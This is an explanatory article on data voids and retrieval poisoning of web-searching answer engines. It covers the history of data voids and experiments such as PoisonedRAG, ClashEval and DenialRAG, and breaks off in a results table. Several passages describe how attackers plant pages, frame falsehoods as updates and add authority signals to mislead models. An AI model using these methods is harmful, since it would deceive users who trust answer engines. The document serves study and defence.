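# Data voids and no-prior questions as targets for retrieval poisoning

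## What are data voids and no-prior questions?

A data void is a search term or question for which little or no reliable content exists on the web. A no-prior question is one for which a language model learned nothing in training that it could use to check an answer. Researchers described data voids in 2018, when search engines still returned a list of links for the reader to choose from. Both ideas apply to answer engines, which are chatbots and search summaries that search the web and write one answer in place of a list of links, such as ChatGPT with web search or the AI Overviews at the top of Google's results.

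*Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe et al., 2026) illustrates the problem with a parent who asks a chatbot whether a supplement called "Ulvexa" is safe for a child. Ulvexa is a hoax. Its promoter chose a name that had nothing written about it online, then published the few pages that mention it. The chatbot searches, finds those pages and writes a confident reply with a few citations. The reply may not tell the parent that one person wrote all the sources.

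### From question to answer

A language model without search answers from its parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training. It has no parametric knowledge of anything that happened after its training cutoff, the date when its training data ends. It also tends to have little knowledge of long-tail entities, which are people, firms, places or products that few documents mention.

Web search is meant to make up for this. According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu*, if the system determines that current information from the web would improve its response, it turns the user's question into one or more search queries, retrieves results and uses them to write an answer with links. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT typically rewrites the question into more targeted queries before sending them to outside search providers. Guerra and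 colleagues add that there can be several rounds of searching and source selection before the model writes anything. The general name for fetching documents and having a model write its answer from them is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

Guerra and colleagues call a fetched page "cited" if the answer contains both its content and a link to it, "used" if the content appears without the link, and "listed" if the link appears without the content. A reader who checks every link can therefore miss a page that shaped the answer.

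How much the model relies on the fetched pages depends on the product. Google's May 2024 post *AI Overviews* explains that the feature combines a customised model with Google's web ranking systems and is built to show only information that top web results support. Google presented this as a protection against made-up answers, and for most questions it probably is, but it also makes the answer depend on whatever the top results say.

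### Retrieval poisoning and what it is not

Retrieval poisoning means placing false documents where a system will retrieve them, without changing the model or its training. On the open web, an attacker publishes a page so that an answer engine will retrieve it and repeat its false claims. *TRIS* (2026), a paper on defences, describes how a well-known attack called PoisonedRAG works. The attacker adds a few documents, written to match one target question, to the collection that the system searches. The retriever ranks them highly for that question, and the model draws on them to give the attacker's chosen answer instead of the true one.

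A little notation shows why an empty subject suits this attack. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) writes the retrieved set for a question q as

T_k(q) = TopK(q, D ∪ A)

where D is the collection of clean documents, A is the attacker's documents, and TopK picks the k documents that the retriever ranks highest for q. The attacker can add to A. The attacker cannot change the question, the clean documents, the retriever or the number k. For a question about basketball, D holds a vast number of relevant documents and A has to outrank them. In a data void D holds almost nothing relevant, so the planted documents can take the top places more or less by default. At the extreme lies an information monopoly, a state in which the attacker's documents are the only relevant ones that can be retrieved.

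Attackers can improve their chances with generative engine optimisation (GEO), the marketing practice of writing and placing web content so that answer engines cite it. Guerra and colleagues credit the term to Aggarwal and co-authors, who found that adding citations to a page ranked fifth could raise its presence in generated answers by up to 115.1%.

A similar-looking attack hides instructions in a page, telling the model to do something the user did not ask for. A planted page instead makes a false claim in ordinary prose, and the model reads and reports it, as its designers intended. A filter that looks for commands would not detect it. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026), a review of web security, distinguishes these routes even when they lead to the same harm. For example, an attacker can get an assistant to give out a phishing link through either poisoned help-page content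 or adversarial prompts.

Training-data poisoning is a different attack that changes what a model learns, so it has to happen before training ends. Retrieval poisoning works on a finished model, and its direct effect stops once the search system no longer returns the poisoned page. Guerra and colleagues assume an attacker who cannot poison training data. The term "LLM grooming" covers both attacks, since it refers to flooding the web with claims so that models either absorb them in training or find them in search. When a chatbot repeats such a claim, the repetition alone does not show which happened.

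The survey *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026) distinguishes between attacks on the wording of a false story, attacks on the social setting around it (fake personas, comments, engagement) and attacks on the evidence that fact-checkers and retrieval systems rely on. Retrieval poisoning is an attack on evidence.

### Where the idea of a data void came from

Search marketers experimented with empty search terms long before they had a name. Nieman Lab's *Watch your language* (2019) recounts a 2004 contest, announced by a company called DarkBlue, to reach the top of Google for "nigritude ultramarine", a phrase that appeared nowhere on the web. Professional optimisers filled the web with the phrase, but the winner was a blogger, Anil Dash, who wrote a single post and asked readers to link to it. Fifteen years later, the post was still Google's top result for the phrase.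 Dash won partly because his blog already had a good standing with Google, so it mattered who published the page even for a phrase with no history.

By 2016, people were using this technique for other purposes. In Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids* (2024), the researcher danah boyd recalls reading forums where users discussed how to beat Google by capturing terms that few people used. Michael Golebiewski, a project manager at Microsoft's search engine Bing, was watching conspiracy theorists, supplement sellers and hate groups refine the same technique. They built many pages around a term so that a curious person would find one after another, whereas a new brand might try to drive traffic to a single website. Golebiewski called the gaps they exploited "data voids".

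The term "data void" reached the public on 11 May 2018, when the research institute Data & Society published *Data Voids*, a short report by Golebiewski and boyd (2018). They observe that search terms differ enormously in how much has been written about them. "Basketball" brings up a seemingly infinite number of results, a random string of letters brings up none, and a long tail of rare terms lies in between. One of their examples of a rare term is "Harrold-Oklaunion", which they describe as a small Texas town of roughly 500 people. Bing and Google both reported tens of thousands of results for it, but the first page was mostly material that weather, property and directory sites generate automatically for every town in the country. Almost nobody searched for the name. Golebiewski and boyd judged that someone could get a website onto that first page relatively easily by creating new pages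 and doing a small amount of search optimisation.

The 2018 definition of a data void covers search terms for which the relevant data is "limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic", so a term with thousands of results can qualify if none of them is any good. Google came to prefer the name "information gap", which it defines similarly, by a limited amount of high-quality content. According to boyd, Google changed the name because it did not want to use a term coined by a Microsoft employee.

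### The five types

The first report listed three kinds of void: those that manipulators exploit after a breaking news event, those they exploit around loaded search terms, and those that passively reflect a bias in society, such as image searches for "CEO" that returned mostly white men. *The Fragmentation of Truth* (boyd, February 2019) listed four, all of them open to manipulation. Golebiewski and boyd listed five in a longer edition of *Data Voids* in October 2019, and later researchers have mostly used that version.

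Breaking news opens a void when an event makes many people search for a name that hardly anyone had searched for before. On 5 November 2017, a gunman attacked a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas. boyd reports that Google and Bing records showed no apparent searches for the town in the previous two years, and early searchers found property listings and census data. Google then drew on Twitter and Reddit for newer content. Far-right groups were already posting there that the gunman belonged to Antifa, a loose left-wing movement, and were using fake accounts to suggest this to journalists. Newsweek then ran an article about the campaign under a headline that called Antifa responsible "according to far-right media". Google's results page cut off those last words, and boyd says people searching for the shooting saw the shortened headline at the top for the first 72 hours.

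With strategic new terms, manipulators create the content before they bring in the searchers. After the Sandy Hook school shooting of December 2012, conspiracy theorists called grieving parents "crisis actors" and spent years producing videos and pages around the phrase. Few people outside their circles had heard it until 2018, when the CNN presenter Anderson Cooper asked David Hogg, a student who had survived the shooting in Parkland, Florida, about the accusation. The interview let Hogg deny it, but also sent viewers to search for the phrase. In extracts reprinted by Nieman Lab, Golebiewski and boyd write that conspiratorial material ranked first in nearly every search context until debunking videos began to overtake it. boyd is slightly wrong to place the phrase's origin in extremist forums after Sandy Hook. The word history *crisis actor* traces it to 31 October 2012, when a blog used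 it to advertise performers for emergency drills. The phrase was obscure enough for conspiracy theorists to give it a new meaning.

Outdated terms leave a gap because writers stop using them before searchers stop looking for them. Search engines favour recent pages, so anyone who still publishes under the old term has an advantage. *Agnotology and Epistemological Fragmentation* (boyd, 2019) gives the example of "social justice". A student hears the term in class and looks it up on YouTube, where the first result is a video from PragerU, a conservative organisation, that presents the idea as a manufactured attempt to suppress the viewer. The term was still in use in 2019 and libraries held plenty on it, but little of that material was on YouTube, which searches only what its users upload. A term can therefore be a data void on one platform even if it is well covered elsewhere.

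Fragmented concepts arise when different groups use different words for the same thing and the search engine does not connect them. Guerra and colleagues retell a case from the summer of 2018, during a scandal over sexual abuse in the Catholic Church. Searches for "Vatican sexual abuse" and "Vatican pedophiles" initially led to separate clusters of pages with different political framings, so a reader could mistake either cluster for complete coverage.

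Problematic queries contain a falsehood or prejudice in the question. The standard example is "Did the Holocaust happen?" Few people who know the history make videos with that title, because they have no reason to ask. Holocaust deniers do, and in early 2019 boyd found that YouTube's first result for the query was a denier's video.

The types overlap. In 2018, Golebiewski and boyd classified "black on white crime" as a problematic search term, while Guerra and colleagues classify it as a strategic new term. The 2019 report rates problematic queries and outdated terms as much easier for search companies to deal with than strategic new terms or breaking news. That seems right, since a company can look in advance for old questions with bad answers but cannot prepare for a phrase that does not exist yet. Guerra and colleagues later adapted all five types to chatbots.

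### Why anyone searches for an obscure term

A data void does no harm until someone searches for the term. Some people do so by accident. Others search for it because someone planted it where they would see it. Golebiewski and boyd list several such places: talk radio, other websites, Wikipedia articles, and search engines' autocomplete suggestions. Those suggestions come from earlier searches, so a group that searches for a phrase often enough can make it appear as a suggestion to strangers.

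News coverage reaches more people than any of these. According to boyd, manipulators first create a large body of content around a term, then push the term into the news at the right moment. The man who murdered worshippers in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019 titled his manifesto with a known white nationalist slogan. boyd thinks he chose it expecting reporters to print the title and readers to look it up.

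Guerra and colleagues call this stage priming, and *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) describes "search directives" that can guide people into voids. Priming is effective because the search feels like independent research. In *Searching for Alternative Facts*, the sociologist Francesca Tripodi studied how two Republican groups look for truth in the news and found that they questioned media reports critically, much as they approached other texts. Guerra and colleagues cite her work for the example of church groups urged to look up a forthcoming tax bill for themselves rather than trust mainstream coverage. They were doing roughly what media literacy teachers recommend, and the manipulation lay in the choice of search terms.

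Many retellings of the case that made data voids notorious overstate how much is known about it. Dylann Roof, who murdered nine people at a Black church in Charleston in June 2015, wrote that he had read the Wikipedia article on the killing of Trayvon Martin and then typed "black on white crime" into Google. He wrote that the first website he came to was that of the Council of Conservative Citizens, a white supremacist group. He told FBI agents a similar story. But KIOS (2017), a radio station, pointed out that nobody can know what Google showed him, because the company does not publish the details of its algorithm. We also have only his word that the search changed him. There is better evidence that news coverage of the murders later diversified the results for the phrase, and that white nationalists moved to a new one, "white victims of crimes by blacks".

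The need for priming also limits which questions an attacker can target. The Ulvexa pages can mislead a parent who asks about Ulvexa, but they are not aimed at one who asks which supplements are safe for children, a question that many reliable pages answer. The promoter first has to make the parent aware of the name, for instance through a post in a parents' forum claiming that nothing else worked.

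### A gap in the web and a gap in the model

Golebiewski and boyd wrote about search engines, which could draw only on the web. An answer engine also draws on what its model learned in training. A data void is a gap in what the web covers, while a no-prior question falls in a gap in what the model learned. Either can occur without the other, so there are four possible combinations.

| | The model learned something it can check against | The model learned nothing it can check against (no-prior question) |
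|---|---|---|
| **Reliable pages exist** | "How does two-factor authentication work?" Both the model's knowledge and other pages can expose a false claim. | "What was on show at the Singapore Airshow 2026?", put to a model whose training ended earlier. Other pages can expose a false claim. |
| **Few or no reliable pages exist (data void)** | "How many rocks should I eat?" Only the model's knowledge can expose a false claim. | "Is Ulvexa safe for my child?" Nothing can expose a false claim. |

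For the Ulvexa question, no other page contradicts the planted one, and the model has no memory of the product that would make the claim look odd. General knowledge may help a little, since a model can know that strangers sell bad supplements, but it does not tell the model whether this one is safe. *Poisoned Playbooks* (2026), a study of AI agents that do computer security work, found that agents with a single poisoned source and no competing evidence consistently adopted false claims that only a test on the running system could have settled. They did so less often when other sources competed, and never when they had strong contrary evidence from their surroundings or their own parametric knowledge.

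The rocks question shows that a model can have the knowledge to reject a false claim and still not use it. Any model trained on ordinary text has learned that people do not eat rocks, yet in May 2024 an AI Overview recommended eating them. Google said that practically nobody had asked the question before and that hardly any page treated it seriously. One of the few pages on the topic was a satirical article that a geological software company had republished on its own site. The AI Overview, in Google's words, "faithfully linked" to it. Google had built the feature to follow top web results, and in this case it followed them even though they contradicted common knowledge.

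Data voids and gaps in a model's training often occur together, because web pages make up much of what models learn from. A firm with only three web pages will also appear rarely in the training data. But reporters can fill a breaking-news void within hours, while the model's gap remains until a developer retrains it. An unfamiliar name can also create a void on the web for a subject the training data covers well. Guerra and colleagues made up the phrase "dual-proof login" for two-factor authentication. The web had little under that name, but a model that connects the phrase to two-factor authentication can use everything it learned about the subject. If it treats the phrase as the name of a new technology instead, it has nothing to draw on.

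The boxes of the table also classify particular questions, not general subjects. The Singapore Airshow is a real event with real coverage, but Guerra and colleagues attached to it an invented claim that small aircraft are always red. A question about the show itself belongs in the top right of the table, while a question about why so many small planes there were red belongs in the bottom right. The coverage may make an answer to the second question look better supported than it is, because it confirms that the show took place, but it contains nothing about the planes' color.

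### What one fluent answer hides

A search for Harrold-Oklaunion in 2018 returned only weather forecasts and directory entries, so anyone could see that the results were thin. When somebody has filled a void, the results also tend to look suspect, with blogs, fringe forums and no reputable sources. Guerra and colleagues argue that an answer engine hides these warning signs, and that this makes the exploit more powerful than it was in ordinary search. The model can write as clearly from three dubious pages as it would about two-factor authentication from a hundred good ones.

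The rock-eating answer illustrates the effect. The Journal (2024) reported that the answer cited geologists at the University of California, Berkeley, for the advice that "you should eat at least one small rock per day". The advice came from a joke article in The Onion, a satirical newspaper, where readers would have recognized it as a joke immediately. Some of the context that made this clear was lost when the software company copied the article, before any AI was involved. The summary kept the part that sounded like expert advice and removed the remaining context, including the rest of the article and its jokes.

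Links give readers back some of the information that a summary removes. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), a study of what chatbots refuse to discuss, contrasts search engines, which point to a list of sources, with language models, which give a single answer and often no further sources. Answer engines with web search do usually show links, and OpenAI advises users to open them because citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect. Links help readers who open them and can recognise a bad source. In a data void, though, the links may all lead to pages by the same author, which readers could mistake for agreement between independent sources.

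The old results page was never a strong defence either. Fewer than 3% of queries on Bing led anyone past the first page of results, and Newsweek's shortened headline misled readers who saw it in a list of links. boyd recalls that search engines of that period never displayed "there is not enough information here", because their designers wanted them to return something, though Google has since put warning banners on some results pages. An answer engine could do better than a list of links because it writes sentences. It could report to the parent that it had found only a few pages about Ulvexa, all from unknown publishers, and nothing to compare them with.

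## Why does a model accept a retrieved claim it cannot check?

A model's prior knowledge strongly affects whether it accepts a retrieved claim. Suppose a question has one true and one false answer, and a model retrieves a page that gives the false one. If such a page is ten times more likely to turn up when its answer is correct than when it is wrong, then by Bayes' rule the page multiplies the model's prior odds on that answer by ten.

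Suppose a retrieved page multiplies the odds of a false answer by ten. If the model initially assigns that answer a 5% probability, the page raises the odds from 5 to 95 to 50 to 95, or about 34%, so the true answer is still more likely. If the model has no prior information and starts at 50%, the page raises the odds from 50 to 50 to 500 to 50, or about 91%.

Language models do not work through this calculation, and the factor of ten is arbitrary, but the example illustrates how a model with no prior view ends up exactly as confident in the answer as it is in the page. If the source is right ten times out of eleven, the model is 91% confident. Anything that makes the page look more trustworthy therefore makes the model more confident in the answer.

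Questions about invented things are even harder for a model. The right answer to a question about Ulvexa, the hoax supplement, is that it does not exist, but nobody will have written this until someone debunks the hoax, because people don't deny the existence of a product they have never heard of. Until then, retrieved pages can make "it is safe" or "it is unsafe" a more likely answer, but not "it does not exist". The model would have to infer that from the lack of other pages, which is difficult because real but obscure places such as Harrold-Oklaunion also have few useful pages.

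### Memory against document

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) measured how often models abandon a correct answer when a document contradicts it. Its more than 1,200 questions cover drug doses, recent news, Olympic records, and dates, names and places from Wikipedia articles. GPT-4o wrote the questions from real pages, so each question came with a document that contained the answer. The researchers first recorded each model's answer without the document. They then changed the answer in the document and asked again with the document attached.

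They also varied the size of the change. For doses, news figures and records, they multiplied the true number by ten different factors, from 0.1 to 10. They moved years by up to a century. For names and places, they made slight, significant and comical changes. Miami became Fort Lauderdale in the slight version, a fictitious city called Marisole in the significant one, and "Miameme" in the comical one.

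The table shows results for six models. In the first three columns of figures, the model's unaided answer was correct and the document was false. In the last column, only the document was correct.

| Model | Kept its correct answer | Took the false answer | Gave another answer | Took the document's answer when only the document was correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 59% | 31% | 10% | 90% |
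| Claude Sonnet | 44% | 40% | 16% | 88% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39% | 49% | 12% | 86% |
| Llama 3 | 21% | 53% | 26% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 33% | 61% | 7% | 90% |
| GPT-3.5 | 24% | 63% | 14% | 84% |

Developers have long since replaced all six models, so the exact rates are out of date. GPT-4o was among the strongest models of its day but still abandoned correct answers about twice as often as Claude Opus, which suggests that general ability predicts resistance poorly.

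The last column shows why developers want models to rely on retrieved documents. GPT-4o answered 9% of the news questions correctly on its own and 97% with the correct article attached. A model that ignored documents would not be fooled by planted pages, but it would be useless for news. The prompt, which Wu and colleagues modelled on those in popular open-source RAG libraries, also encouraged this reliance by instructing the model to use the retrieved text. GPT-4 relied on the text less when they gave it a looser prompt that allowed it to use reasonable judgement.

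Models switched to the document's answer less often when they were more confident in their own. Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the probability a model assigned to the words of its unaided answer, which was available for three of the models. For every ten-point rise in this probability, the rate of switching fell by 1 to 4.5 percentage points, depending on the subject. Even going from no confidence to complete confidence would cut the rate by only 10 to 45 points, less than the 57-point gap in the odds example.

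The size of the change also mattered, even when the model did not know the answer. Asked where Ivan Rybovalov was born, GPT-4o said Kharkiv, but the correct answer was Simferopol. It repeated the document's answer when that was Sevastopol, a real city in the same region, but not when it was "Simpsonsopolis". In another example, a US congressman became chairman of a House committee in 1976, and GPT-4o's own answer was a year off. It accepted a document that gave 1965 but rejected 1899 and 2053. A model can therefore use general knowledge to reject absurd answers even when it has never learned the correct one. This is little help against a planted page, since an attacker has no reason to write something absurd.

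The rates at which models took the false answer cover only questions they could answer unaided, so they exclude no-prior questions. The last column of the table is a closer guide because it covers cases where the model did not have the right answer. In those cases, the model followed the document 79% to 90% of the time. Those documents were true, but a model that does not know a fact has little way to tell a true document from one with a small, plausible change. It is reasonable to infer that models would adopt plausible falsehoods at a similar rate on no-prior questions, but this remains an inference, partly because many of these models had a wrong belief rather than no belief.

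Wu and colleagues also tested the models with four related documents added to the altered one. GPT-4o then replaced a correct answer with the false one in 38% of cases, down from 58%, and Claude Opus did so in 24%, down from 29%. A data void may not contain any related documents to add.

### Are newer models better at this?

Tests on more recent models suggest that the problem has not gone away. Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026), in *DenialRAG*, took 100 questions from each of three standard collections: Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO. For each question they added one false passage to the documents that the system searches. The retriever then gave the model the five passages it ranked highest. A passage that simply asserted a wrong answer had these success rates:

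| Model | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33% | 44% | 25% |
| GPT-5.2 | 55% | 66% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46% | 46% | 30% |

Both newer models did worse than GPT-4o on all three collections. This test differs from ClashEval, however, because Zhurekbay and colleagues did not check what the models knew without documents. They kept only questions that the system answered correctly before they poisoned it. Their scoring may also overstate the problem, because it counts an attack as successful if the wrong answer appears anywhere in the reply, even if the reply rejects it.

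Zhurekbay and colleagues also tested an earlier attack that presents the false answer as an update. The passage says that older sources gave the correct answer but that newer records have replaced it. Against GPT-5.5, this succeeded on 76%, 91% and 69% of questions in the three collections, far more often than the plain assertion. A likely reason is that the model can check a plain assertion against the answer it remembers, but cannot tell from memory whether the facts have changed since. They did not test this explanation, and the update passage may also have been more persuasive in other ways.

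### How attackers deal with what the model knows

Researchers who design these attacks treat the model's own knowledge as an obstacle. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) planted five false texts for each target question. With Google's PaLM 2, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the target questions from Natural Questions. They found that some attacks failed because the retriever also returned genuine texts. Others failed even when every retrieved text was planted, because the planted text itself mentioned the correct answer.

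One of those texts, written by GPT-4, described an imaginary universe in which the acetate ion (CH3COO-) is renamed "sulfate". GPT-3.5 was given the text and still answered "acetate ion". Zou and colleagues call this "parametric bias", an existing term that they apply to the narrow case where a planted text prompts the model to recall something it learned in training. Their analysis does not show how often a model still answers correctly when a false text leaves the truth out. On a no-prior question, the model has no learned answer to recall.

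They also varied how many of the five retrieved texts were false. On Natural Questions, the attack succeeded on 48% of questions with one false text, 84% with three and 100% with five. With five, it also succeeded on 100% of the HotpotQA questions and 99% of the MS-MARCO ones. These were ordinary questions, such as who wrote the theme for *Mission: Impossible*, and the system answered 70% to 83% of them correctly without an attack. What PaLM 2 had learned about them gave it almost no protection when all five texts were false. By supplying all five, the experimenters created something close to an information monopoly on well-covered subjects. The prompt probably contributed, since it instructed the model to answer from the supplied texts and to say it did not know if the answer was not there.

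An attacker with a single document faces more resistance. *One Shot Dominance* (2025) attributes this to models preferring answers that several retrieved documents share and answers that match what they already know. To test the effect of prior knowledge, the paper identifies 118 of 600 HotpotQA questions that GPT-3.5 could answer without any documents. It then changes the answers in genuine documents to false ones and mixes the altered documents with correct ones in different proportions.

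When half the documents were correct, GPT-3.5 gave the false answer 38% of the time, GPT-4 41% and GPT-4o 18%. When three-quarters were correct, GPT-4o gave it only 2.5% of the time. Knowledge and competing documents together were a strong defence against a plain falsehood, but adding signs of authority, such as an institution's backing and a recent date, made that defence much weaker. GPT-4o's rate of false answers then rose from 18% to 56% with half the documents correct, and from 2.5% to 46% with three-quarters correct.

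The experiment cannot separate the effect of the model's knowledge from that of the correct documents, because both were present throughout. Both are absent for a no-prior question in a data void, so an attacker may not need the signs of authority that are needed on a familiar question.

Zhurekbay and colleagues' own attack also targets the model's memory. Their passage names the correct answer and explains it away as a mistake. On Natural Questions, removing this denial cut the average success rate across four models from 79% to 58.5%. But against GPT-5.5, the full passage did no better than a plain assertion. On a no-prior question, an attacker could leave out the denial, because the model has no competing answer for the passage to explain away.

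### Does it help to tell the model to be careful?

A simple precaution is to tell the model to scrutinise what it retrieves. Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *DisarmRAG*, tested this with three models, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen-Max, on Natural Questions. They ran five published attacks under different instructions, and report that common system prompts cut the average success rate from 82.3% to 22.3%. The results in their main table give a slightly smaller drop, from about 77% to 27%:

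| Instruction in the prompt | Average attack success in the main table |
|---|---|
| Keep the answer short | 77% |
| Use real-world knowledge | 43% |
| Check the retrieved text for false information | 39% |
| Check the text and use real-world knowledge | 27% |

Either way, the drop is large for a sentence or two of instruction. Some of it arises because the 77% starting point came from a prompt that favoured the attacker. The prompt asked for a short answer, which Dai and colleagues note suppresses the model's tendency to correct errors.

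Zhurekbay and colleagues found a similar effect in a newer model. Across the three collections, a prompt with sceptical instructions cut the success rate of a plain false passage against GPT-5.2 from 55%, 66% and 40% to 14%, 19% and 15%. The same approach helped much less with Mistral 7B, a much smaller model, where the rates fell from 68%, 73% and 61% to 61%, 69% and 54%. Smaller models tend to know less, which may explain part of the difference. They may also be worse at following the instructions.

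None of these experiments tested a no-prior question, so we can only infer how much of the protection would remain there. Dai and colleagues explain the effect by saying that the model compares the retrieved text with its internal knowledge. If that is right, most of the benefit should disappear when the model has no relevant knowledge, and an instruction to use real-world knowledge would not help. An instruction to check for false information could still help the model detect a contradiction, an absurd claim or a suspicious source, but a well-made planted page can avoid all of these. Defences that consult the model's memory have the same limit.

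The instruction to be careful could also help by leading a model to respond that it cannot confirm the claim, even if it cannot detect that the claim is false. The experiments measured how often the attacker's answer appeared, so they do not show how often a model would respond this way to a no-prior question.

### How can researchers tell that a model has no belief?

To settle the matter, researchers need questions on which the model has no prior, but it is hard to show that a question qualifies. *One Shot Dominance* tested whether GPT-3.5 knew an answer by asking for it without documents. A correct answer showed that the model knew it, but a wrong answer does not show that the model has no prior, since it may firmly hold a mistaken belief. Low confidence is not a reliable sign either. In ClashEval, Llama 3 answered only 7% of the news questions correctly, yet gave its answers an average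 probability of 61%.

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, used a two-stage test to find false claims about which GPT-4o mini, whose training cutoff was October 2023, had no specific knowledge. They took 20 events or topics in the news after that date and asked the model when each happened, whether it had reliable knowledge of it, and which facts it could recall. They kept an event only if the model placed it after its cutoff, recalled no facts and gave the lowest confidence rating. Eight passed, including the 2024 Paris Olympics and the collapse of a bridge in Baltimore in March 2024. The other twelve included long-running subjects such as climate change and 5G, which the model already had information about.

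The second stage tested individual claims, because a model can know nothing about an event and still recognise a false claim about it. The researchers had an AI model write 800 false claims about the eight events, then asked GPT-4o mini to judge each one as true, false or uncertain and to choose a basis for its judgement.

| Basis that the model reported | False claims |
|---|---|
| No reliable basis | 398 |
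| General knowledge of the subject | 370 |
| Resemblance to a familiar conspiracy theory | 31 |
| Recall of specific facts | 1 |

Although the model reported no knowledge of any of the events, only about half of the claims left it without a reliable basis for judgment. For example, it did not need information about the World Economic Forum's 2024 meeting in Davos to reject the claim that the forum implants microchips in people. Conspiracy theories about the forum were already common before the cutoff, so the model lacked a reliable basis for judging only 17% of the false claims about that meeting. The share was between 55% and 63% for the Olympics, the bridge collapse and two other events.

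A model can therefore have some relevant prior information even when a question concerns an event after its training cutoff. If an attacker repeats an old conspiracy theory about the new event, the model may recognise the theory from its training data. A mundane, specific falsehood about the same event is harder to detect.

A weakness of the method, which Guo and colleagues acknowledge, is that both stages rely on the model's own reports and neither examines its training data. One of the eight events is Project 2025, a conservative plan for reorganising the US government. The model reported no reliable knowledge of it, but the researchers' own list of true statements dates it to 2022, well before the cutoff. The training data may well have contained something about it that the model either did not retain or did not report.

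The classification does predict how well the model distinguishes true claims from false ones. Guo and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rate the believability of a sample of the false claims, along with 40 true ones, on a scale from 1 to 7. The model played 50 simulated survey respondents and had no retrieved documents. Where it had reported general knowledge, it rated true claims 1.27 points higher than false ones on average. Where it had reported no basis, the gap was only 0.28 points.

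They then added a prompt asking whether, to the best of the model's knowledge, the claim was accurate. The prompt had no effect on GPT-4o mini for the claims without a basis. Gemini 2.5 Flash, tested on its own set of such claims, improved by 0.28 points. These results support the suspicion that telling a model to be careful has little effect when it has no facts to apply. The support is indirect because rating an isolated claim in the role of a survey respondent is quite different from answering a question with retrieved pages.

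A longer briefing worked better. It described common persuasion techniques, with a reminder that persuasive wording does not make a claim false, and it widened GPT-4o mini's gap on the claims without a basis by 1.38 points. A model that lacks the facts can evidently still get some information from how a claim is written. It is less clear whether this would help against a planted page that imitates a plain encyclopedia entry.

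### Which subjects are models likely to know?

Testing every question this way would be slow, so it would help to predict from the subject alone what a model is likely to know. The subject's popularity is an obvious predictor, because models tend to know little about obscure subjects.

ClashEval allows a rough comparison between well-known and obscure subjects, although it did not measure popularity. Its questions about Olympic records concern widely reported facts, while its questions about years, names and places come from randomly chosen Wikipedia articles, including one about a village in Iran with 35 inhabitants. Without documents, Llama 3 answered 38% of the Olympic questions correctly and between 16% and 29% of the others. The difference was smaller for GPT-4o, at 63% against 45% to 58%. These results fit the idea that models know more about well-documented subjects, and that stronger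 models know more about obscure ones. The questions also need different kinds of answers, so popularity may not explain the whole gap.

When an event happened can matter more than how well known it is. Every model scored by far its worst on news, between 6% and 11% unaided, even though the articles were among the Associated Press's top headlines from March 2024.

A model can know a lot about a popular subject without knowing the particular fact in question, as with the planes at the Singapore Airshow. ClashEval, for example, includes a question about how many points the basketball player Paige Bueckers scored in a tournament final on 6 March 2023. A model that didn't know the answer would still know enough to reject a claim of 300 points, but probably not one that was off by five.

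## How often does a single planted page reach the answer?

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers either gave the false document to the model or added it to a collection they controlled. On the open web, a search engine must first find the page, and the answer engine must then pick it from the results. To measure how often a planted page passes both steps, Guerra and colleagues invented 56 harmless claims, published one page about each and asked three answer engines about them. The planted page appeared in 31% of the responses, but the rate ranged from 0% to 78% depending on the website and the answer engine.

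### What the attacker can do

The attacker in this experiment can publish ordinary web pages but has no special access to the answer engine and cannot tamper with search results. The attacker can therefore choose only which of the five types of data void to exploit, how visible a website to publish on, and whether to give the page features thought to attract citations.

The user is an ordinary person with free access to an answer engine who has already come across the planted term or claim and wants to know more. Guerra and colleagues did not study how the user came across it. They counted the attack as successful if the response cited the planted page, used its content without linking to it, or merely listed it as a source.

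### How the researchers made the voids

Two of the researchers wrote 90 short claims about business, health, law, politics and technology. One was that green jackets at an AI summit in New Delhi were coordinated political branding. Another used the name "pig-bucket expenditure" for pork-barrel spending. Their colleagues removed anything that might harm a stranger who came across it, including an invented medical regimen and a claim about hidden vaccine side effects.

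To check that a claim was a void, they asked ChatGPT-5.2 for everything it could find on the subject. The claim qualified if ChatGPT searched the web and reported finding little or nothing. They relaxed this rule for fragmented concepts, where a search is supposed to find something about the original idea. They kept 56 claims, ten to twelve of each type.

This check used ChatGPT, one of the three systems the researchers later tested, so it shows more about what ChatGPT could find than about what the web contained. Just before publishing the pages, the researchers asked ChatGPT about 23 of the claims again. It denied 17 and connected the other six to real concepts. Three of those six answers also contained unsupported statements, so ChatGPT could go wrong on these subjects even before the planted pages were published.

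ChatGPT-5.2 wrote the pages, each 700 to 1,000 words long, and two researchers checked them. Every page contained a few distinctive made-up details that would identify it as the source if they appeared in a response. For example, the page claiming that small aircraft are always red referred to an "AeroColor Safety Study 2025" and a "Prof. Benji Nato".

The researchers published the pages at three levels of visibility:

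- High: 20 pages went on a website more than six years old, which other sites linked to and Google indexed automatically.
- Medium: 21 pages went on new websites with no history, and the researchers submitted them to Google by hand.
- Low: 15 pages went on similar new websites, which the researchers left for search engines to discover.

They asked ChatGPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about each claim in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone. The excited version added something like "I am curious about", and the sceptical one expressed doubt or asked whether the claim was plausible. The 56 claims, three models and three tones produced 504 responses.

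Answer engines do not give the same response every time, so the researchers repeated the questions daily and waited for the results to settle. They took their final measurements 25 days after launch, when more than 80% of the voids had the same result as in the previous run on every model. But only 66% to 77% had kept the same result throughout the last five days, so someone asking on a different day could well have seen a different answer.

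### What they found

Of the 504 responses, 144 cited the planted page, five used it without a link and seven listed it. Those 156 successes give a rate of 31%. None of the 135 responses about low-visibility pages contained the page in any form. Excluding those responses, the success rate was 42.3%.

| Visibility | Gemini 3 Flash | ChatGPT-5.2 | Sonar Pro | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
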